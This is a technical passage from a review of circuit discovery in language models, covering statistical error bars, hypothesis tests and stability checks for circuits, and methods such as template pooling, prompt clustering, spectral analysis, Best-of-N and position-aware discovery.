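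The same distinction affects error bars. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 82.0 to 86.6 percentage points for the gap between the manual IOI circuit's agreement on correct answers and its agreement on errors. They computed the interval by resampling prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it accounts for a new draw of prompts from the same templates but not for new templates. Resampling whole templates would probably give a wider interval.

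### A cap on the error for most prompts

An average can hide rare failures. A finite sample can't show how bad the worst prompt is, but it can give an upper bound on, say, the 95th percentile of the error, the level that 95% of prompts stay below. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts this requires, measuring error as the KL divergence between circuit and model.

Sorting the sampled errors and taking the value 95% of the way up the list underestimates the true 95th percentile about half the time. Adding a margin such as 0.01, which means taking the value 96% of the way up, makes an underestimate less likely. This value is too low only if unusually many of the sampled prompts happen to have small errors, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

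A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 1,282 prompts. The cap is the 1,231st smallest error, which is the 52nd largest. On average, about 1,218 of the 1,282 errors will be below the true 95th percentile. The cap is too low only if at least 1,231 errors are below that percentile, and the chance of that is under 5%.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
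| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

A wider margin needs fewer prompts but gives a looser cap. With 59 prompts, the cap is the largest error in the sample, which could be far above the 95th percentile.

The method works for any distribution of errors, but it requires independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that their million pairs aren't independent, because they came from combining 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones. If they count the pairs as only 1,000 samples, their confidence in the upper bound on the 95th percentile is about 92% with a margin of 0.01.

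Templates cause a similar problem. If a researcher draws 1,282 prompts independently from 15 templates, the cap holds for further prompts from those templates. For other wordings, the effective number of prompts is a rough guide, and with an r of 0.3 it can't exceed 50, which is fewer than the 59 needed for even the loosest cap in the table.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the usual faithfulness threshold with formal statistical tests. Three of them check for properties that an ideal circuit would have:

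- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the other way round. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after they ablate the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge from a random path that they had added to it.

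Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were in small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the correct circuit is known, and these behaved as expected. Of the other four, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the three tests. The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on only 24% of prompts, and they could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness.

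Two further tests are easier to pass because they compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit fell short of the ideal, but it was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones with 90% of the model's edges.

All five tests depend on the dataset that defines the task. The equivalence and independence tests treat its prompts as random draws from the task, so a circuit that passes would probably behave similarly on more prompts of the same kind. The comparisons with random circuits and the minimality test keep the prompts fixed and randomly sample circuits or edges instead, so their p-values don't account for new prompts or new templates. Shi and colleagues state that they assume a fixed experimental setup and that conclusions can differ significantly between setups.

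A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't show a problem, and a small dataset often misses one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. Anyone who reports a pass on these two tests should therefore report the number of prompts.

### A threshold for stability

A researcher can also check whether the search keeps returning the same edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest rerunning the search on at least 100 resamples of the discovery set and calling the circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits is above 0.8. They call this a tentative guideline that the field needs to discuss.

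A Jaccard similarity of 0.8 is a fairly strict threshold. Two circuits of equal size reach it only if they share about 89% of their edges, so two 20-edge circuits can each have at most two edges that the other lacks. Méloux and colleagues averaged only 0.561 across all models and tasks in their own bootstrap tests.

The bar measures only sensitivity to the sample of prompts, so a circuit can clear it while depending entirely on one template. Punzo and colleagues repeated their searches on three different discovery samples, and the resulting circuits had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. They then tested the circuits on passive sentences from another dataset, such as "Amanda was respected by some". Qwen 3 4B chose correctly between people and things in 84% of these sentences, but its circuit did so in only 33%. GPT-2 small's circuit was 95% accurate on this test. But when the answers also changed from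 common nouns to names, its accuracy fell to 5%, while the full model's was 86%.

Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts would set a stricter standard. Each new discovery set would omit some templates and repeat others, so a circuit would be stable only if its edges didn't depend much on which templates were in the set.

### What a held-out set can't settle

A test set stops being held out once a researcher uses it to choose between circuits. Suppose 20 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and the test measures each with an independent error of about 0.04. The best of the 20 will score about 0.87 on average, and its advantage will disappear on new prompts. Researchers can easily reuse MIB's public test split this way, which is why the benchmark needs a private one. A researcher working alone can get the same protection by writing a second set of templates and not using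 it until the end.

A circuit can fail the test for several reasons. In the invented results above, the score of 0.41 could be due to an unlucky sample, an edge that the search missed, a different mechanism in the model, or replacement prompts poorly suited to this template. Telling these apart takes further searches and ablations on the template where the circuit failed.

Passing a held-out test is also limited evidence, because no list of templates is complete. The 15 IOI templates are all English sentences that introduce two people together and stop just before a name. A circuit that passes on all of them could still fail on a dialogue, a question, or a story in which the two people appear in different paragraphs. Adding templates narrows this gap, but a researcher can at most state which kinds of variation the test included.

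Some circuits don't need to hold up on other kinds of prompts. If a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 small completes one sentence pattern, a circuit that works only on that pattern is a good answer, and a random split of prompts that follow the pattern is the right test.

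## Can a search depend less on the wording of its prompts?

A held-out set can show that a circuit fails on new wordings, but finding a better circuit requires changing the search. Conductance scoring makes a search less sensitive to which prompts the researcher samples, but those prompts still come from the same templates. Other proposals change which prompts go into the search, how the search combines them, or how it lines up their tokens.

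### Pooling several templates

The simplest remedy is to search on several templates at once, as most IOI studies already do. Experiments by Rai and colleagues show how much this can help, because their two-person variant of IOI pools ABBA and BABA prompts. The table compares the circuit found on this pool with the circuits found on each order alone, all in GPT-2 small. None of these searches used passive prompts, so the last column tests the circuits on an unseen wording.

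| Search method | Circuit found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| EAP-IG | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | both, pooled | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Direct ablation | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Direct ablation | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Direct ablation | both, pooled | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On passive prompts, the pooled circuit did better than the ABBA circuit and worse than the BABA circuit under both methods. Pooling might therefore be a reasonable compromise for a researcher who doesn't know in advance which order gives the better circuit.

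On ABBA prompts, however, the pooled circuit did worse than the BABA circuit, which was found without any ABBA prompts. A good circuit of this size exists, so adding the ABBA prompts must have pushed some of its edges below the cut-off. Pooling caused fewer problems in the larger models. In Qwen, the pooled circuit scored 1.02 on passive prompts, the closest of the three circuits to a perfect score.

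Pooling can also produce a union of mechanisms, as it did when Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding. They repeated the mixing experiment with proportions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In GPT-2 small, they mixed IOI prompts with sequence completion prompts. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the circuit reached 88% of the IOI-only circuit's score on IOI, and at 40% it matched that score. A circuit can therefore include most of the edges needed for one kind of prompt even when those prompts are a minority of the mixture.

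Rai and colleagues say that mechanisms can merge, not that they always do. With plain EAP in Llama, for example, the circuit from an equal mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The circuit from entity binding alone scored 0.49 on that task.

A union is fine for someone who wants a small subnetwork that works on many wordings, but someone who wants to explain the computation has to separate the mechanisms again.

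### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose separating the prompts first. Their general procedure, data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), divides the prompts into groups that seem to use similar computations and then runs an ordinary search on each group. DCD-Cluster is one way to form the groups:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, and record each edge only as kept or not.
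3. Compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers using k-means, a standard clustering method.
5. Find one circuit per group.

The first step adds little work, since EAP-IG already computes a score for each prompt before averaging. The clustering does not use the task or template labels.

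#### Setting the number of groups

K-means needs to know the number of groups, K. For mixtures of different tasks, Rai and colleagues chose K with the gap statistic:

Gap(K) = (average log W on random data) − (log W on the real data)

W is the total spread of the points within their clusters. Splitting any data into more clusters reduces W, so the formula measures how much tighter the real clusters are than clusters in structureless data. Rai and colleagues tried every K from 2 to 20, compared each with 20 random datasets, and chose the smallest K whose gap was no more than one standard error below the gap for K+1. This gave 7 groups each for GPT-2 small and Qwen, and 11 for Llama.

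The rule failed on variants of a single task. It typically chose about 10 clusters for mixtures of two or three variants, which split the prompts of one variant across several clusters. Rai and colleagues therefore set K, the number of clusters, to the true number of variants. Those results show how well the clustering works with the right K, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

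#### Faithfulness inside and outside the group

When the mixture contained different tasks, every cluster in all three models held prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, three clusters held sequence completion prompts and four held IOI prompts. The sequence completion circuits were highly faithful on their own task and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. As a control, Rai and colleagues randomly divided the same prompts into groups of the same sizes. The resulting circuits worked about equally well on both tasks.

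Variants of one task were harder to separate. Separation worked best for the seven pairs in which each variant's circuit had failed on the other variant. In the four IOI pairs, every prompt fell into a cluster dominated by its own variant, and in the three entity binding pairs, 87% to 99% of prompts did. Different cluster circuits were clearly faithful to different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random.

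Clustering separated names from letters perfectly in all three models, so each cluster's circuit should behave much like the one Rai and colleagues found on that variant alone. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.73 on names and 0.56 on letters, while the letters circuit scored 0.83 on letters and 0.60 on names. Even in this clear case, each circuit recovered more than half of the behaviour on the other group.

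The clusters were not consistently better than random groups on the 129 of 136 pairs that transferred in one or both directions, so the method mostly finds differences that are already large.

The clusters do agree with other evidence on name order. Most ABBA and BABA prompts went to different clusters in GPT-2 small but shared a cluster in Qwen and Llama. Franco and colleagues had also found a clean split by order in GPT-2 small when they traced individual prompts.

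Prompts can form a clean cluster based on their edge scores even when their circuits are interchangeable with those of other prompts. In Llama, 199 of the 200 prompts for the easiest kind of sequence completion formed their own cluster, although circuits for all three kinds had transferred to one another. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms for this sort of reason. Any errors in the EAP-IG scores also affect the clusters, as do the choices of distance, compression and clustering algorithm.

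Dividing the prompts also increases sampling noise, because each search has fewer to work with. If about 600 discovery prompts are split into 11 groups, each search gets roughly 55.

The test prompts came from the same variants as the discovery prompts, so these results don't show how well the circuits work on a new template. It is also unclear which circuit to use for a new prompt. Rai and colleagues checked that the circuits jointly cover the test prompts by using the circuit that scored best on each prompt. They use this only to check coverage, because the best of several circuits can score well even if the grouping is meaningless.

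### Averaging over paraphrases

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues try to remove the effect of wording by giving the search several paraphrases of every prompt. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices instead of edges. It also needs no corrupted prompts, so the ranking can't depend on the choice of replacement values.

SCA starts with 100 prompts for a task and five paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, it computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect performance. It then averages the five gradients for each prompt. If the wording adds independent noise to each gradient, averaging cuts that noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

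SCA next divides the model into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. In each block, it applies a singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients. This finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the gradients they account for. SCA keeps the leading directions that together account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length. The score of a unit u (a head or an MLP matrix) in block B is

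score(u) = c(B) × share(u)

c(B) = ‖ (1/N) Σ gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ ‖

Here gᵢ is the averaged gradient for prompt i within the block, and N is the number of prompts. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so c(B) is 1 if all 100 gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. The share is the fraction of the kept directions that falls on the unit's weights, adjusted for the number of those weights. A unit therefore ranks high if its block responds consistently across prompts and the unit accounts for much of that response.

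#### How SCA compares with EAP

Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and a version of EAP-IG based on KL divergence on twelve tasks. They swapped the top-ranked heads' activations between clean and corrupted prompts and measured how quickly the model's behaviour changed as they included more heads. With a good ranking, swapping a few heads produces most of the change.

In GPT-2 small, SCA was about as good as the three EAP methods on nine tasks, including IOI and greater-than with years. On four of the nine, it beat all three methods within the first ten heads. On gendered pronouns, people's professions and greater-than with prices, it needed 20 to 40 heads to produce about 80% of the change, while the EAP-IG methods needed 5 to 15.

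Results were weaker in Pythia-160M. Zhang and colleagues count six tasks as comparable, but on one of these SCA needed about 40 heads to reach the full effect, while the EAP methods needed about 10. SCA was slower or less steady on four more tasks. On the two greater-than tasks, the model's own effect was too small to give usable scores for any method.

They also checked the rankings against the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit. The top ten heads from SCA and from EAP-IG were all in that circuit. SCA was good at finding the heads that act late in the IOI computation, but further down the list it missed many duplicate token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name. SCA's average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first, was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods.

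#### How many paraphrases does it need?

For IOI, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases per prompt and varied how many SCA used. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Paraphrases per prompt | Average precision | Share of top 10 in the published circuit | Share of top 26 in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.967 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.933 | 0.615 |
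| 8 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.603 |
| 15 | 0.651 | 0.867 | 0.577 |

They chose five paraphrases mainly because five did best on the top 26 heads and gave the decomposition more gradients. But five paraphrases scored 0.615, which is 16 of the 26 heads, and two scored 0.577, which is 15, so the difference is one head.

More paraphrases didn't help, though they should have if wording were a large source of error that averaging removes. There are at least two possible reasons. Two paraphrases may already remove most of the noise, or agreement with the published circuit may be an unsuitable measure. Researchers found that circuit on templated prompts, so a ranking that depends less on those templates could agree with it less. The experiment also has no condition with one wording per prompt, so it can't show whether paraphrasing helps at all.

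Wording affects the gradients. On IOI, the average distance between the gradients of two paraphrases was 57% of the average distance between those of two different prompts. This ratio ranged from 13% on a simple subject-verb task to 81% on a task about coloured objects.

The paraphrases also vary less than the name suggests. A language model drafted the paraphrase templates, and the researchers checked them. Each paraphrase had to end with the same token as the original and mention the critical name or number equally often. These rules keep the task the same, but they exclude prompts like DoubleIO. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test on wordings held out of the search, which would be the most important evidence for a claim of independence from wording.

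SCA is quick on small models, taking 1.5 to 3 minutes for a task in GPT-2 small, but it stores a gradient for every weight it analyses. Storing these gradients took about 50 GB of memory and another 80 GB of temporary storage for a model with 124 million parameters. Larger models would need a version that uses less memory and storage.

### Searching paraphrases for one prompt's circuit

To explain a model's answer to a single prompt, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on that prompt. EAP-IG does this poorly when run on that prompt alone. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found from single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

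Wu and Barez noticed that searching on a paraphrase of a query sometimes found a better circuit for that query than searching on the query itself. Their Best-of-N method therefore generates nine paraphrases, runs EAP-IG on the query and each paraphrase, and builds ten circuits of the same size. It then tests all ten on the original query and keeps the most faithful.

They measure faithfulness with a variant of the normalised score:

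NDF = 1 − |1 − normalised score|, with 0 as the minimum

NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. Normalised scores of 0.7 and 1.3 both give an NDF of 0.7.

The gain was large on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reached an average NDF of 0.6. A search on the query alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, for the same score. Averaging the edge scores over the query and its paraphrases did no better than using the query alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

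Wu and Barez defined paraphrases differently for each task. They had GPT-4o reword the multiple-choice questions, and they reordered the numbers in the arithmetic prompts. For IOI, they used nine other prompts drawn at random from the dataset, so the names and templates could change too.

Wu and Barez tested whether the ten searches find variants of one mechanism by comparing 500-edge circuits for one randomly chosen IOI prompt. The comparison included the circuits found on the prompt and its paraphrases, and one based on edge scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. All the circuits shared 66 edges. Two random sets of 500 edges in GPT-2 small would share only about eight, so the circuits clearly have a common core. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one found on the original prompt. However, the comparison covers only one prompt, and the overlap doesn't show how much of the behaviour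 the 66 edges produce by themselves.

#### Why the winning circuit needs a separate test

Best-of-N reports the same score that it used to choose the circuit, so part of the winning score may be luck. Suppose a useless search produced circuits with NDF scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. One circuit would score 0.5 on average, but the best of ten would average 10/11, or about 0.91. Adding candidates can't lower the winning score, so a score that rises with N doesn't show that the circuits are improving as explanations.

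The real candidates are not random, and an experiment on gender bias suggests that the NDF score is informative. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun. For each prompt, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features, to find gender-related features in the best and worst of ten circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuits. They had selected these prompts because the best circuit's NDF was above 0.8, so the difference may be smaller on other prompts.

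A direct check would be to choose the circuit on some paraphrases and score it on others. A circuit that explains how the model answers a question should usually still work after a light rewording. Running Best-of-N on ten random circuits of the same size would also help, by showing how high the best one scores.

### Matching tokens by role

The remedies described so far don't help when a circuit is tied to token positions and an extra word shifts the later tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* solves this by labelling parts of the prompt by role. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both get the label "subject", although "Black Plague" is longer.

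The labelled parts, called spans, follow a schema, an ordered list of roles that covers the whole prompt. The search scores each edge at every token position, including edges that carry information between positions through attention. It adds the scores within each span, averages the totals over the prompts, and builds a circuit whose positions are spans. To test that circuit on a prompt, the method activates each chosen edge at all the tokens in the matching span.

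Writing schemas by hand takes time, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. In one version, Claude also received a mask showing which tokens most influenced the model under study. On greater-than prompts, the schema written without the mask put all four digits of the start year in one span. Adding the mask led Claude to separate the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did, and the small circuits were more faithful.

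The researchers tested IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and IOI and a gender bias task in Llama-3-8B. They measured how often the circuit's top token matched the model's. In all four cases, circuits with position labels reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones. Schemas written with the mask did about as well as human-written ones, and slightly better on IOI in Llama.

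Part of the reduction in circuit size comes from how the edges are counted. A position-blind circuit has to keep each of its edges at every token, while a position-aware circuit keeps an edge only at the positions where it uses it. This makes the circuit more precise, but it doesn't show that the circuit holds up on new wordings. The researchers drew 500 discovery prompts and 500 test prompts at random from each dataset, so the same templates could appear in both.

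The method also requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. If the labels are "indirect object" and "subject", ABBA and BABA prompts need separate schemas. Labels such as "first name" and "second name" would let one schema cover both, but the same span would then hold the answer in one type of prompt and the wrong name in the other.

Role labels can also supply the circuit with information that the model has to compute, as happened in the DoubleIO experiment. A schema with a span for the subject's second mention could do the same.

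### Comparing the remedies

The methods address different problems, so a researcher could combine some of them. For example, role labels could make prompts of different lengths comparable, and clustering could then separate prompts that use different edges.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling templates | features peculiar to one template | can merge mechanisms or drop edges that one template needs | how the benefit grows with the number of templates |
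| DCD-Cluster | different mechanisms in one dataset | fewer prompts per circuit, and someone has to choose K | new templates, and how to assign new prompts to a group |
| Spectral Circuit Analysis | noise from wording, and dependence on corrupted prompts | writing paraphrases, and a lot of memory | wordings kept out of the search, and a comparison with no paraphrasing |
| Best-of-N | noisy edge scores on a single query | ten searches for each query | the winning circuit on fresh rewordings of the query |
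| Position-aware discovery | tokens that move when the sentence length changes | writing and applying a schema | templates kept out of the search, and prompts with a different order of roles |

Pooling is the only one of the five with scores on a wording that the researchers left out of the search. In GPT-2 small, those scores were lower than the scores from a search on BABA prompts alone. Training sparse models is a more drastic option that changes the model instead of the search. In the coding tasks that Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested, it didn't give different templates a common circuit.
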